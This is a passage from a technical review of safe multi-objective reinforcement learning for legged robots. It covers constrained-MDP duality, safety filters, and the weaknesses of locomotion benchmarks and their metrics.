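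More data reduces the sampling error but not the bias, and the guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose the constraint limits the probability of a violation, and the designers want a sampling error of one percentage point and accept a 0.1% chance that the guarantee fails at some point in 1,000 updates. The formula then gives about 304,000 runs per update to estimate the constraint. Estimating the direction of improvement has its own data requirement, which grows at least in proportion to the number of network parameters. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the version they ran on robots does not meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

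### Putting a price on cost

Most safe-learning algorithms handle the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, like the price on cost in Yao and colleagues' method. For a fixed set of preference weights, let $V$ be the weighted return, $C$ the average cost and $b$ the budget. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-b\big).$$

$L$ falls by $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the budget and rises by $\lambda$ for each unit below it. When $\lambda$ is fixed, maximising $L$ is an ordinary problem with a single reward. The algorithm then raises $\lambda$ if the policy is over budget and lowers it if the policy is under.

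For any nonnegative Lagrange multiplier, the highest value of $L$ is an upper bound on the best return within the budget, because the penalty term never lowers $L$ below the return of a policy that stays within the budget. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best return within the budget.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because the problem is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap.

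The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, a record of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums over this record. Averaging two policies' records gives the record of a policy that randomises between actions. So if one policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 10, and another has a return and cost of 0, some policy has a return of 5 and a cost of 5. The best return therefore rises with the cost limit along a curve that never bends upwards, which makes the dual bound exact.

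For neural networks, the result is approximate. The gap is at most proportional to the network's error in representing an arbitrary policy, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. Paternain and colleagues note that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they can't represent every policy.

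They illustrated the theory in a small grid where two bridges led to a goal and the shorter one was unsafe. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take the longer one. When the researchers merged neighbouring cells so that the policy treated them as the same cell, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grids the agent did not learn to reach the goal.

### Why the constrained problem is more than a weighted one

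A safety constraint is more than another weight. Paternain and colleagues call the constrained and weighted problems equivalent in the sense that they trace the same Pareto front. Lin and colleagues, citing this result in their work on PDOA, call the constrained problem "uniquely equivalent" to an unconstrained one with an extra weight on cost. A new pair of policies shows that this second claim is too strong.

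Policy A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, policy B has a reward and cost of 0, and the cost budget is 5. With a penalty weight of 1, the weighted score is reward minus cost, so A and B both score 0, and either policy or any mixture of them maximises the score. However, A's cost is twice the budget, and B stays within the budget but earns no reward. The best policy within the budget is an even mixture of the two, with an average reward of 5 and an average cost of 5.

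The theorem holds here, since adding back the budget term, $1 \times 5$, gives a dual bound of 5, which is exactly the reward of the even mixture. But it doesn't give an engineer a policy. A, B and the mixture all score the same at the optimal Lagrange multiplier of 1, so knowing that value doesn't help to choose between them. The agent strictly prefers A at 0.99 and B at 1.01, so no multiplier singles out the mixture. The zero gap also depends on allowing mixtures. If the robot must commit to either A or B, the best safe reward is 0 and the dual bound is still 5, so the gap is 5.

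*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* traces the problem to a general difference between single-reward and constrained problems. A single-reward problem always has an optimal policy that uses no randomness, but a constrained problem may not. The post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three at random, every strategy wins equally often, but only random play is safe if the opponent starts to adjust.

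The right multiplier also depends on the user's preference. If a user doubles the weight on A's reward, A earns 20 and the multiplier must rise to 2. If it stays at 1, A scores 10 and B scores 0, so the system runs A every time. A multiplier trained for one set of weights therefore does not guarantee safety for another.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the four researchers who proved the zero-gap result, gives a more concrete example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the room that connects them. If the weights on the two rooms are low, the robot spends half its time in the connecting room. If either weight is high, it goes to that room and stays there. At the one setting in between, every policy scores the same. The robot therefore doesn't learn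 to divide its time as required under any fixed weights.

### Mixing, switching and caution

The most direct remedy is to use the mixture, with the robot tossing a coin before each episode to choose between A and B. This meets the budget on average, but half of the episodes still have a cost of 10, twice the budget. That may be acceptable if the limit concerns gearbox wear, but if it concerns injuries, few operators would want to explain that a coin toss had selected the risky policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes a similar point about accountability in autonomous driving, but adds that checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

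Randomising within the episode can reduce how often the robot goes over budget. Suppose A earns its 10 by taking ten shortcuts, each with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A robot that tosses a coin at every shortcut also averages a cost of 5, but it goes over budget in about 38% of episodes instead of 50%. A robot that counts can take five shortcuts and then stop, so its cost is exactly 5 every time. The countdown in the Constrained Decision Transformer is valuable for this reason.

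Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a different kind of memory. They add the multiplier to the policy's state and train the policy for many values of it, much as a preference-conditioned policy is trained for many weights. After deployment, the program keeps updating the multiplier from the costs it observes. In the example, suppose each episode of A raises the multiplier by 0.3 and each episode of B lowers it by 0.3. The multiplier starts at zero, and the robot runs A four times, raising it to 1.2. The robot then switches to B and alternates between the two from then on.

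Under the stated assumptions, the long-run average satisfies the constraint with probability one, which is stronger than satisfying it in expectation. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. However, a long-run average allows early violations, which is a concern when the constraint is a safety limit. The first four episodes incur a cost of 40 against a combined budget of 20, and the average recovers only because later episodes dilute the excess. The robot must also keep measuring its costs accurately for as long as it operates.

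The same analysis shows that ordinary Lagrangian training may meet the limit only on average over training, because the policy can swing between too risky and too cautious as the Lagrange multiplier rises and falls. An engineer who stops training and saves the latest network may therefore save a policy that exceeds the limit. Averaging all the policies would solve this, but storing every network is impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

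A simpler remedy is to deliberately set the weight on cost too high, as PDOA does with its inferred weight. At a weight of 1.1, the robot always picks B, which is safe in every episode but earns 0 instead of the mixture's 5. The loss is smaller when there are many policies between the extremes. Choosing how far to raise the weight still requires measuring the costs of the policies it would select.

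All of this assumes that the environment behaves in one fixed way. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem with a nonzero duality gap, in which the policy must meet its constraint under a range of possible dynamics. The gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value. Averaging two occupation measures works only if both come from the same dynamics, but the worst-case dynamics may differ between policies.

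### Zero violation with several objectives

Li and colleagues give the most complete guarantee for safe MORL. With high probability, every policy their algorithms run during learning satisfies the constraints, and so does the policy they return. The proof covers several objectives, unknown dynamics and unknown costs.

The first algorithm, CSTRL, learns a policy for one set of preference weights. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses the counts to estimate rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Each estimate has a margin of error that shrinks as the count grows. CSTRL adds the margin to the reward estimates, which encourages the agent to explore actions it has rarely tried. When it checks safety, it also adds the margin to the cost estimates and uses the transition probabilities that give the highest cost while remaining consistent with the data.

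Exploration would be impossible if the agent could run only policies that it already knew to be safe, so CSTRL relies on a fallback policy that the designers know to be strictly within the budget. Before each run, it works out a pessimistic cost $U$ for its new candidate policy. If $U$ is above the budget $b$, it runs the fallback, whose cost is $g$, with probability

$$\psi=\frac{U-b}{U-g},$$

and otherwise runs the candidate for the whole episode. With a budget of 5, a fallback cost of 1 and a pessimistic estimate of 9, $\psi$ is 0.5. The expected cost is then at most half of 9 plus half of 1, which is 5.

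"Zero constraint violation" therefore means that the expected cost, averaged over the random choice between the candidate and the fallback, stays within the budget. Individual episodes can still exceed it. In this example, the candidate can run in half of the episodes, with an expected cost of 9, without this counting as a violation. In the first episode, the candidate acts completely at random. If an episode has 100 steps and each can cost up to 1, CSTRL runs this random candidate with a probability of 4% and the fallback with a probability of 96%. That may be fine if the budget limits battery use, but not if a robot is moving among people. The paper's stepwise version has the same limitation, since it restricts the expected cost at a given step.

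The second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores once and accepts any weights later. During exploration, it earns reward for visiting states and actions where uncertainty remains, and it then plans from the stored data alone. The safety guarantee covers both stages, so in theory a user can change the weights as often as they like. The guarantee holds for the budgets and dynamics that applied during exploration.

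The error bounds describe how far the returned policy may fall short of the best safe one. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the largest terms are

$$\phi\,H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{A/T}\quad\text{for CSTRL},\qquad \phi\,H^4S^2\sqrt{A/T}+\frac{H}{\sqrt K}\quad\text{for PF-CSTRL},$$

where $K$ is the number of planning steps. For a limit on total cost, $\phi$ is $H^2/(b-g)^2$, which grows as the fallback's cost approaches the budget. Halving the distance between them quadruples $\phi$ and multiplies the necessary episodes by 16.

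These are worst-case bounds, and actual learning could be much faster, but they are far too large to certify a robot. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps, a budget of 5 and a fallback cost of 1, returns range from 0 to 100, and reducing CSTRL's term to 1 would take about $4\times10^{27}$ episodes. PF-CSTRL would need ten million times as many because it doesn't know the preference in advance.

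The main theorems assume that the designers know the fallback and its exact cost. The paper's example of a fallback is a slow, rule-based driving controller. Li and colleagues also work out what happens when the designers know less.

| What the designers know | What the learner does first | Violations | Effect on $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe fallback and its cost | Nothing extra | None | None |
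| The fallback but not its cost | Runs the fallback until it has a reliable estimate | None | Up to 4 times larger |
| Only that a safe policy exists | Searches for one | Possible throughout the search | At most 4 times its value for the safest policy |

In the example, assuming a million episodes in all and a 1% chance of failure, measuring an unknown fallback cost could take about 99,000 episodes, all of them safe. Searching for a fallback is much worse, because the bound on the length of the search is around 60 trillion episodes, and any of them may go over budget. The paper describes the total violation as constant, which means that it stops growing once the search ends, but it can still be enormous.

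The paper's proofs assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous. Even rounding ten measurements to ten levels each gives ten billion states. The proofs also need policies that can randomise, and Li and colleagues leave non-random policies to future work. The paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence about walking robots, simulated or real. It does establish that safe exploration and later changes of preference are compatible in principle.

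### Safety filters

A safety filter takes the decision about safety away from the learned policy. It checks whether the robot could still stay safe after each action the policy proposes, and substitutes a safe action if not. The filter uses only the state and the proposed action, so changing the preference weights does not affect it.

A wheeled robot that is moving at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. The filter lets the policy choose the speed while the nearest obstacle is farther away than the stopping distance, and brakes when the two distances become equal. If a user asks for more speed, the robot reaches this point more often but still stops in time. Many filters express this rule with a control barrier function, a number that is positive in safe states and that the filter keeps at or above zero.

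This kind of protection applies to each action in each episode, so it avoids the problems with averages and coin tosses. Mestres and colleagues object that filters do not directly address the problem of finding the best policy under a constraint. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) partly answers this objection by proving that an agent trained with a permissive enough filter can eventually achieve the same return as the best safe policy. In Safety Gymnasium tasks, the filtered agents had no violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones by the end. The guarantee holds only if the policy still runs through the same filter after training.

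In exchange, a filter needs a reliable model of how the system moves, or at least of its worst case. On a wet floor, the same robot might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 2 metres to stop. The filter would still start braking only 1 metre from the obstacle, and the robot would hit it at about 1.4 metres per second. Designers could set the distance at 3 metres to be safe on either floor, but the robot could then never reach a shelf 2 metres from a wall, and the filter would no longer be permissive enough for Oh's result. For a legged robot, the filter would have to predict whether the body can recover its balance from its current posture, which depends on friction, load and the timing of each footfall.

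## What do locomotion benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

The proofs assume conditions that a walking robot rarely meets, so the case for trusting an adapted policy rests mostly on test scores. Lin and colleagues built CMO-HalfCheetah to test PDOA, and it is one of the few tasks with both several rewards and a cost budget.

### One task from start to finish

HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged body that runs along a straight, level, empty track. Its two rewards are for speed and for saving energy, and each step above a set speed limit adds a cost of 1. The loosest of the six cost budgets, 250, would let the body break the speed limit for a quarter of a 1,000-step episode.

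The user's requests come from a fixed list of six pairs of weights, from 0.5/0.5 to 1/0. Lin and colleagues trained policies at these six pairs to record their data, and drew the demonstrations from the same six. If the first weight is for speed, as the order of the objectives suggests, no request gives energy more weight than speed. Combining the six pairs with six budgets gives 36 targets. Lin and colleagues ran each target five times with each of three seeds, so the result for this task rests on 540 runs.

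For each budget, the score consists of the average weighted return, the hypervolume and the highest cost at any of the weights. A good score supports only the claim that, on this body and track, the method finds policies that suit the requested weights and mostly keep the number of speeding steps within the budget. Broader claims depend on the benchmark's validity, which it can lack entirely even if it gives the same score every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey about evaluating language models, distinguishes content validity (whether the tasks cover the relevant domain) from predictive and ecological validity (whether scores support claims about future or deployed behaviour).

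### A gait that ignores the robot's state

One way to find out what a task demands is to try a very simple method on it. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint a fixed rhythm that takes no account of where the robot is, how fast it is moving or whether it has fallen. Engineers call this open-loop control. The desired angle of joint $i$ at time $t$ is

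$$q_i(t)=a_i\,\sin\big(\theta_i(t)+\varphi_i\big)+b_i ,$$

where $a_i$ sets the size of the swing, $b_i$ its centre and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one rate while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All the joints share these two rates. A search program tries 30 settings at a time, compares the total reward each one earns, and moves towards the better ones.

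The oscillator policy has about a dozen parameters, while SAC, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, trains about 27,000 times as many on average. The oscillators still depend on a low-level controller that uses the angle and speed of each joint to compute torques, so the method has feedback about the joints but not about the body's balance or progress.

Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with SAC, PPO, the older DDPG, and ARS, a random search over simple linear policies. Each method had a million training steps and ten seeds. The last column shows the oscillators with three times as much training.

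| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3× training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The PPO results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the error margins, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The oscillators were competitive with PPO overall, but they beat SAC only on Swimmer. On the other four tasks they earned between 23% and 47% of SAC's score, or between 38% and 78% with the extra training. Even these percentages overstate their performance on Ant, because the standard reward includes a point for every step on which the body stays in a healthy posture. Over 1,000 steps,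 this bonus could account for most of their score of 1,235.

Feedback can still matter in these tasks, since SAC uses its observations to score more than four times as high as the oscillators on HalfCheetah. But the oscillators get a respectable score without reacting to anything, and a policy can come to depend on a sensor it doesn't need. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor reading, SAC's performance fell quickly, yet a version trained with that noise learned to ignore the reading and did well. Faulty sensors had no effect on the oscillators, but random pushes did, and the oscillators cannot recover from a fall.

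The ranking reversed on a real, cat-sized quadruped. SAC averaged 0.81 metres per second in simulation and 0.04 on the robot, while the oscillators averaged 0.55 and 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that did no damage in the simulator but could wear out or break real motors. Neither method trained with domain randomisation, which might well have helped SAC, so the result is better evidence about how well simulated speed predicts real speed than about the best SAC can do.

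*A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later reported that a second open-loop method performed comparably to SAC on Ant and HalfCheetah, although its episodes lasted only 100 steps, which leaves errors little time to build up. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023), by contrast, found that performance depended heavily on which sensor readings a policy received. Policies that received the four most important readings performed 94% to 99% as well as policies that received all of them, while policies that received only five less important readings reached 12% of the full forward speed when trotting and 6% when bounding. The findings may be compatible, because a designer can build a rhythm into the policy, whereas a network that has to produce one from its sensor readings needs the right readings.

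Raffin and colleagues used a single reward and no cost, so they did not show that a blind gait would do well on a test of trade-offs or safety. But one might, because a slower rhythm would probably save energy and keep the body under a speed limit. A set of fixed gaits could therefore cover part of the front in CMO-HalfCheetah. Training the oscillators on HalfCheetah took two minutes, so testing this with one gait for each of the 36 targets would take little more than an hour. If those gaits came close to the published scores, the scores would not be evidence that an adapted policy can notice danger.

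Ray and colleagues point out that an agent cannot succeed in Safety Gym by memorising a path, because the layout changes. The velocity tasks have no layout to vary.

### What the simulated runner never has to deal with

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine difficulties that keep reinforcement learning out of real systems. The table compares them with conditions in a task like CMO-HalfCheetah.

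| Difficulty in real systems | In the simulated task |
|---|---|
| Data is scarce and costly | Data is cheap |
| Sensing, acting and rewards involve delays | No delays |
| Many sensor readings and possible actions | A moderate number |
| Limits that the system should rarely or never break | One speed limit, with a budget for breaking it |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Exact readings and a fixed body and floor |
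| Several goals, or goals that nobody has stated clearly | Two goals with exact formulas |
| Decisions must arrive in time | The simulator waits for the policy |
| Learning from old records | Included |
| Operators need explanations | Absent |

The task includes several goals, a limit and learning from recorded data, which is more than most benchmarks offer. The missing difficulties matter most in combination. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested many of them separately, chose versions mild enough that an algorithm still came close to its best score, and then combined those versions. In the easy combination, observations and actions arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late, each sensor had a small chance of failing for a step, the body's proportions varied slightly, and there was some noise.

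D4PG, one of the two algorithms tested, scored 983 on a simulated walker with none of these difficulties, 514 with the easy combination of them, and 75 with the medium combination. On the humanoid, the corresponding scores were 934, 103 and about 1. The agents trained with the difficulties present, which gave them a chance to adapt that a policy would lack if it first encountered a delay after deployment. Both algorithms date from 2018 and neither was designed for such conditions, so newer methods may do much better. Even so, passing a separate test for each difficulty is weak evidence that a policy can handle them together.

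The combinations left out safety limits and multi-objective rewards, so they do not show what would happen to a cost budget. A simple calculation suggests that delays alone could push costs well over budget. If readings arrive three steps late, a body that drifts over the speed limit will tend to stay over it about three steps longer. With 20 such violations in a run, the extra cost is 60, more than twice Safety Gym's budget of 25.

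Researchers often add such difficulties to existing tasks. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, notes that most benchmarks for such agents are standard tasks whose dynamics or rewards change over time. It recommends designing benchmarks around the defining features of the problem instead. Unclear goals are especially hard to add to an existing task. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that a system's owners often don't know clearly what they want to optimise, and only discover other measures that matter after an agent has optimised the first one. Operators may also take a safety limit for granted and never write it down. A benchmark that gives an exact formula for every reward and cost leaves out the work of identifying these measures and limits.

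### A speed limit in place of harm

The cost in a velocity task is 1 for each step the body is over the speed limit, however far over it is. Suppose the limit is 3 metres per second. A policy that runs at 3.1 for 100 steps has a cost of 100, and one that runs at 9 for 10 steps has a cost of 10. The second scores as ten times safer, but at 9 metres per second the body has more than eight times as much kinetic energy and would hit anything in its way much harder.

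The cost and one of the rewards also both depend on the robot's speed. To stay safe, the policy only has to control that speed. It never has to recognise a hazard, predict what another body will do or choose between two dangers. The task is therefore a fair test of whether an algorithm can stay within a numerical limit, but it gives little evidence about whether a robot can avoid hurting someone.

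Other suites have costs that are closer to physical damage. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster collection of safety tasks, keeps the all-or-nothing cost for speeding but adds a height limit whose cost grows the further the robot exceeds it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues include limits on joint angles, dangerous falls and the force on each foot, but they designed these limits to stop the robot from harming itself, and none involves a bystander. Safety-Gymnasium's closest equivalent to a bystander is the "gremlin", a moving object that can interact with the robot but has no fear of it and no preference about how close it comes.

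Ray and colleagues discuss the general objection that a badly designed cost function leads to unsafe behaviour just as a badly designed reward does, so constraints only move the problem of saying what people want. They reply that a system could learn costs from human data, and that a rule against striking people stays relevant whatever the robot's task. This is a good argument for keeping costs separate from rewards, but it gives no reason to think that a policy trained to obey a speed limit on an empty track has learned anything about people.

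Some of these weaknesses are scoring problems that are easy to correct. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the Hopper and Swimmer velocity tasks with a budget of zero and reports the probability that a run is safe, so readers can tell when a good average includes a few bad episodes.

The preferences are as artificial as the costs. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), on humanoid control, draws 50 sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, the same distribution it uses in training. With two objectives, this distribution would put about 41% of the weights within 0.1 of an extreme, compared with 20% if they were evenly spread. In *MO-Playground*, a toolbox for multi-objective robotics, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) spread the weights evenly and can add the extremes deliberately. They mention that the most energy-efficient policies may stand still. Such a policy is a legitimate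 end point of the Pareto front, but someone who asks a delivery robot to save its battery presumably still wants it to deliver the parcel.

Most of these tasks also have only two objectives. Adding more makes testing much harder, since weights at intervals of 0.1 give 11 combinations for two objectives and 3,003 for six. Computing time has been another obstacle, but Janwani and colleagues have reduced it considerably. They took about two hours to approximate a front for six objectives, including smoothness, efficiency and arm swing, on a simulated humanoid called BRUCE.

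### Does the policy do what the user asked?

Hypervolume does not measure whether a policy follows the requested weights, because it depends only on the set of outcomes, not on which request produced each one. In the invented example from the start, policies A, B and C together covered an area of 61. A policy that ignored the weights and always behaved like B would cover 49, or 80% of the total. A policy that reversed the weights, running the energy-hungry A whenever the user asked to save energy, would cover the full 61.

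Average weighted return is better if the researchers pair each request with the behaviour it produced, as Lin and colleagues do. At weights of 0.8/0.2, 0.5/0.5 and 0.3/0.7, the right choices average 2.87 and the backwards policy averages 0.53. But always running B averages 2.33, so a policy that ignores the user's weights loses less than a fifth of the score.

The same thing happens with trained agents. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compares a preference-conditioned agent with ordinary PPO, which never receives the preference weights, on three games with three objectives each. PPO had the larger hypervolume in a battle-arena game (1.33 to 0.37) and in Snake (1.17 to 1.02), while the preference-conditioned agent had the larger hypervolume in Tetris. PPO had simply learned to play well,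 and a few strong outcomes near the middle of the objective space can cover more volume than a wide spread of weaker ones.

One proposal is to check each objective with a rank correlation. The researcher runs the agent at many weights, ranks the runs by the weight on one objective and again by the return on that objective, and measures how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means that the return always rises with the weight, and −1 means that it always falls.

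| Game | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Battle arena | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Snake | −0.16 | −0.66 | 0.96 |

Hypervolume would not have shown how the agent responded to the weight on each objective. In Tetris, the agent responded properly to all three weights. In the battle arena, the weight on attacking towers had almost no effect. In Snake, raising the weight on the corpse objective tended to lower the return on that objective, which the researchers suspect is due to the reward design.

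A weak agent can score 1 on rank correlation by changing its behaviour very slightly in the right direction. The measure also leaves out safety cost unless someone applies it to the safety setting, as Syed and colleagues did with MoMo's risk dial. The evidence comes from games, so it does not show how often locomotion policies fail to follow the weights they are given. Still, there seems to be little reason to leave the check out, since it would take almost no extra work for researchers who already run their policies at dozens of weights to compute the hypervolume.

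### What the benchmarks are good for

Much of this criticism applies to conclusions that a careful researcher would never draw. Locomotion benchmarks are mainly tools for comparing algorithms, and they have advantages over a warehouse robot for that purpose.

The first is that training runs can be repeated quickly. Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies, so a comparison needs several random seeds. If the results follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Tomilin and colleagues saw the same pattern in CRAX, where the intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. They used ten seeds, with 500 million training steps per run and 128 test episodes for each final policy. This was practical because CRAX trains up to 200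 times faster than comparable suites that run on CPUs. Many older studies used only three seeds, a weakness of those studies that faster simulators have made much easier to fix.

Shared benchmarks also let researchers compare methods. Tomilin and colleagues ran seven safe-learning methods under the same conditions, with a budget of 25, and found that none was best on every task. A team that tested only its own method on its own robot could not have discovered this. Familiar tasks also make it easier for reviewers to spot an odd result. Castro makes this point about Atari games in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), and argues that researchers can still learn how their methods work from a benchmark with little room left for higher scores. Castro also recommends looking at each game separately rather than relying on an overall average. The oscillator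 results support that advice, since an average would have hidden the reversal on Swimmer.

A simulator also records every speed, torque and violation exactly, whereas on a real robot the sensor that measures the cost may be wrong. But the simulator does not reveal the best possible policy. PDOA was evaluated against the best its own trained policy could do at any weights, and nobody knows how far that is from the true safe Pareto front.

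Several teams are working on this gap. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) first choose a policy and its values, then construct a noisy system in which that policy is provably optimal, so an algorithm's score can be compared with an exact target. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) takes the idea towards tasks with abrupt changes or hidden information. The tasks in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also have a known optimal policy, and researchers can control how far a test departs from the training conditions. A version with several rewards and a cost budget would let researchers measure the distance to the safe front directly. However, these systems are less realistic because they are mathematical constructions that nobody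 will deploy.

Failure in a simulator is harmless, so researchers can run policies they expect to be too dangerous to test near people, such as the plain decision transformer that went far over its budget. These failures are also more informative than successes. If a method cannot keep to a speed limit on a level track with perfect sensors, there is little reason to expect it to do so on a wet floor with delayed sensor readings.

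For legged robots, the benchmark tasks are less artificial than they look. Operators of walking machines care about speed, energy use and staying upright, and a speed limit is a plausible rule for a robot that works indoors. Raffin and colleagues criticise these environments but note that they have served as a benchmark for the algorithms that engineers now deploy on robots. The simulated bodies are less realistic than the tasks. Janwani and colleagues class MO-Gymnasium as unrealistic because its bodies do not correspond to existing robots, and they modelled their own humanoid on a real machine. Their six-objective results are still simulated, but another team could test the same trade-offs on the physical robot, which is impossible with HalfCheetah.

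## Do adapted policies hold up when the environment changes?

A locomotion benchmark usually keeps the same floor, body and motors throughout training and testing, so there is only one Pareto front to learn. A warehouse robot walks on dry concrete and wet tiles, with and without a load, and each condition can have a different front.

### A different floor has a different front

The table shows the invented policies A, B and C again, along with a new policy, E. Policy E takes short, flat-footed steps, which do not slip on the wet floor as long strides do.

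| Policy | Speed, dry | Energy, dry | Speed, wet | Energy, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | 4 | −9 |
| B | 7 | −3 | 5 | −4 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| E | 6 | −4 | 6 | −4 |

On the dry floor, B dominates E, so the front is A, B and C. On the wet floor, E dominates both A and B, so the front is C and E. Suppose a system learned on the dry floor and a user sets weights of 0.8/0.2. The system runs A on both floors, but A's weighted return falls from 6.4 on the dry floor to 1.4 on the wet one, where E would earn 4.0. The user can't fix this by changing the weights, because the system would not have kept E, which was dominated on the dry floor.

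Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a multi-objective contextual Markov decision process. A context $c$ is one setting of the environment, such as a level of friction or a set of body masses. Each context has its own multi-objective problem:

$$\mathcal M(c)=\langle S,\,A,\,T^{c},\,R^{c},\,\mu^{c},\,\gamma\rangle .$$

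All contexts share the same states $S$, actions $A$ and discount factor $\gamma$, but they can differ in their transition probabilities $T^c$, list of rewards $R^c$ and distribution of starting states $\mu^c$. The context stays fixed during an episode.

An agent in this setting can aim either to learn every policy that is undominated in at least one context, which here means all four policies, or to find the policy with the highest average weighted return across contexts for each set of weights. If half of all episodes take place on the wet floor, then with weights of 0.8/0.2, A averages 3.9, B averages 4.1 and E averages 4.0. B has the highest average, although A is better on the dry floor and E is better on the wet one. A robot that could tell the floors apart would use the better policy on each and average 5.2.

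If the robot can measure the context, designers can add it to the policy's input. *AMOR* (2025), on controlling animated characters and robots, similarly gives the policy a description of the task along with the weights. If the context is hidden, the agent has to infer it from how its body responds. For example, a foot that slides further than expected after a push is a sign of a slippery floor. Hopper and HalfCheetah normally observe joint positions and speeds but not friction, so Teoh and colleagues also gave their agents the previous two states and actions.

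### Comparing fronts across environments

Raw hypervolume is a poor way to compare results from different floors, because a low figure could mean either a bad policy or a difficult floor. Teoh and colleagues therefore divide by the best result available in each context. They first rescale each objective so that 0 is its lowest value on the optimal front and 1 is its highest. The normalised hypervolume generalisation ratio is then

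$$\mathrm{NHGR}=\frac{\mathrm{HV}_{\text{norm}}(\text{learned front})}{\mathrm{HV}_{\text{norm}}(\text{optimal front})},$$

where both hypervolumes use the origin as the reference point.

Suppose the optimal front, after rescaling, passes through (0, 1), (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 0). The first and last points cover no area, so its hypervolume is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A learned front with the points (0.5, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3) has a hypervolume of 0.30 + 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.36, where 0.15 is the area that both points cover. The ratio is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, whereas a perfect agent would score 1 in every context.

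The ratio can understate how useful an agent is. With two objectives, an agent that matched both ends of the optimal front exactly but found nothing in between would score 0, even though it would perfectly suit anyone who cared about only one objective. The ratio can also be too high. The true optimal front is usually unknown, so Teoh and colleagues approximate it by pooling the results of specialists, which are agents trained only in that context. If the specialists are weak, the generalist looks better than it is.

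### How the generalists did

The study tested eight multi-objective algorithms on six domains, with five random seeds each, although some algorithms could not run on every domain. All the agents trained with domain randomisation, so the environment parameters changed with each training episode. The study then tested the agents in a fixed set of environments, mostly at the edges of the parameter ranges. The slippery Hopper, for example, had a tenth of the normal friction. The "hard" Hopper had the same slippery floor, very little joint damping, an almost weightless torso and foot, and a heavy thigh and leg.

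The table gives the best algorithm's score in each domain. The generalisation ratio is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. The last column, a second measure from the same study, is the agent's weighted return averaged over many sets of weights, divided by the same average for the optimal front.

| Domain | What changes | Best generalisation ratio | Best utility ratio |
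|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Gravity, wind, engine power, starting position | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | Body masses, joint damping, friction | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid | Body masses, joint damping | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| LavaGrid | Layout and value of each goal | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | Body masses, friction | 0.28 | 0.20 |
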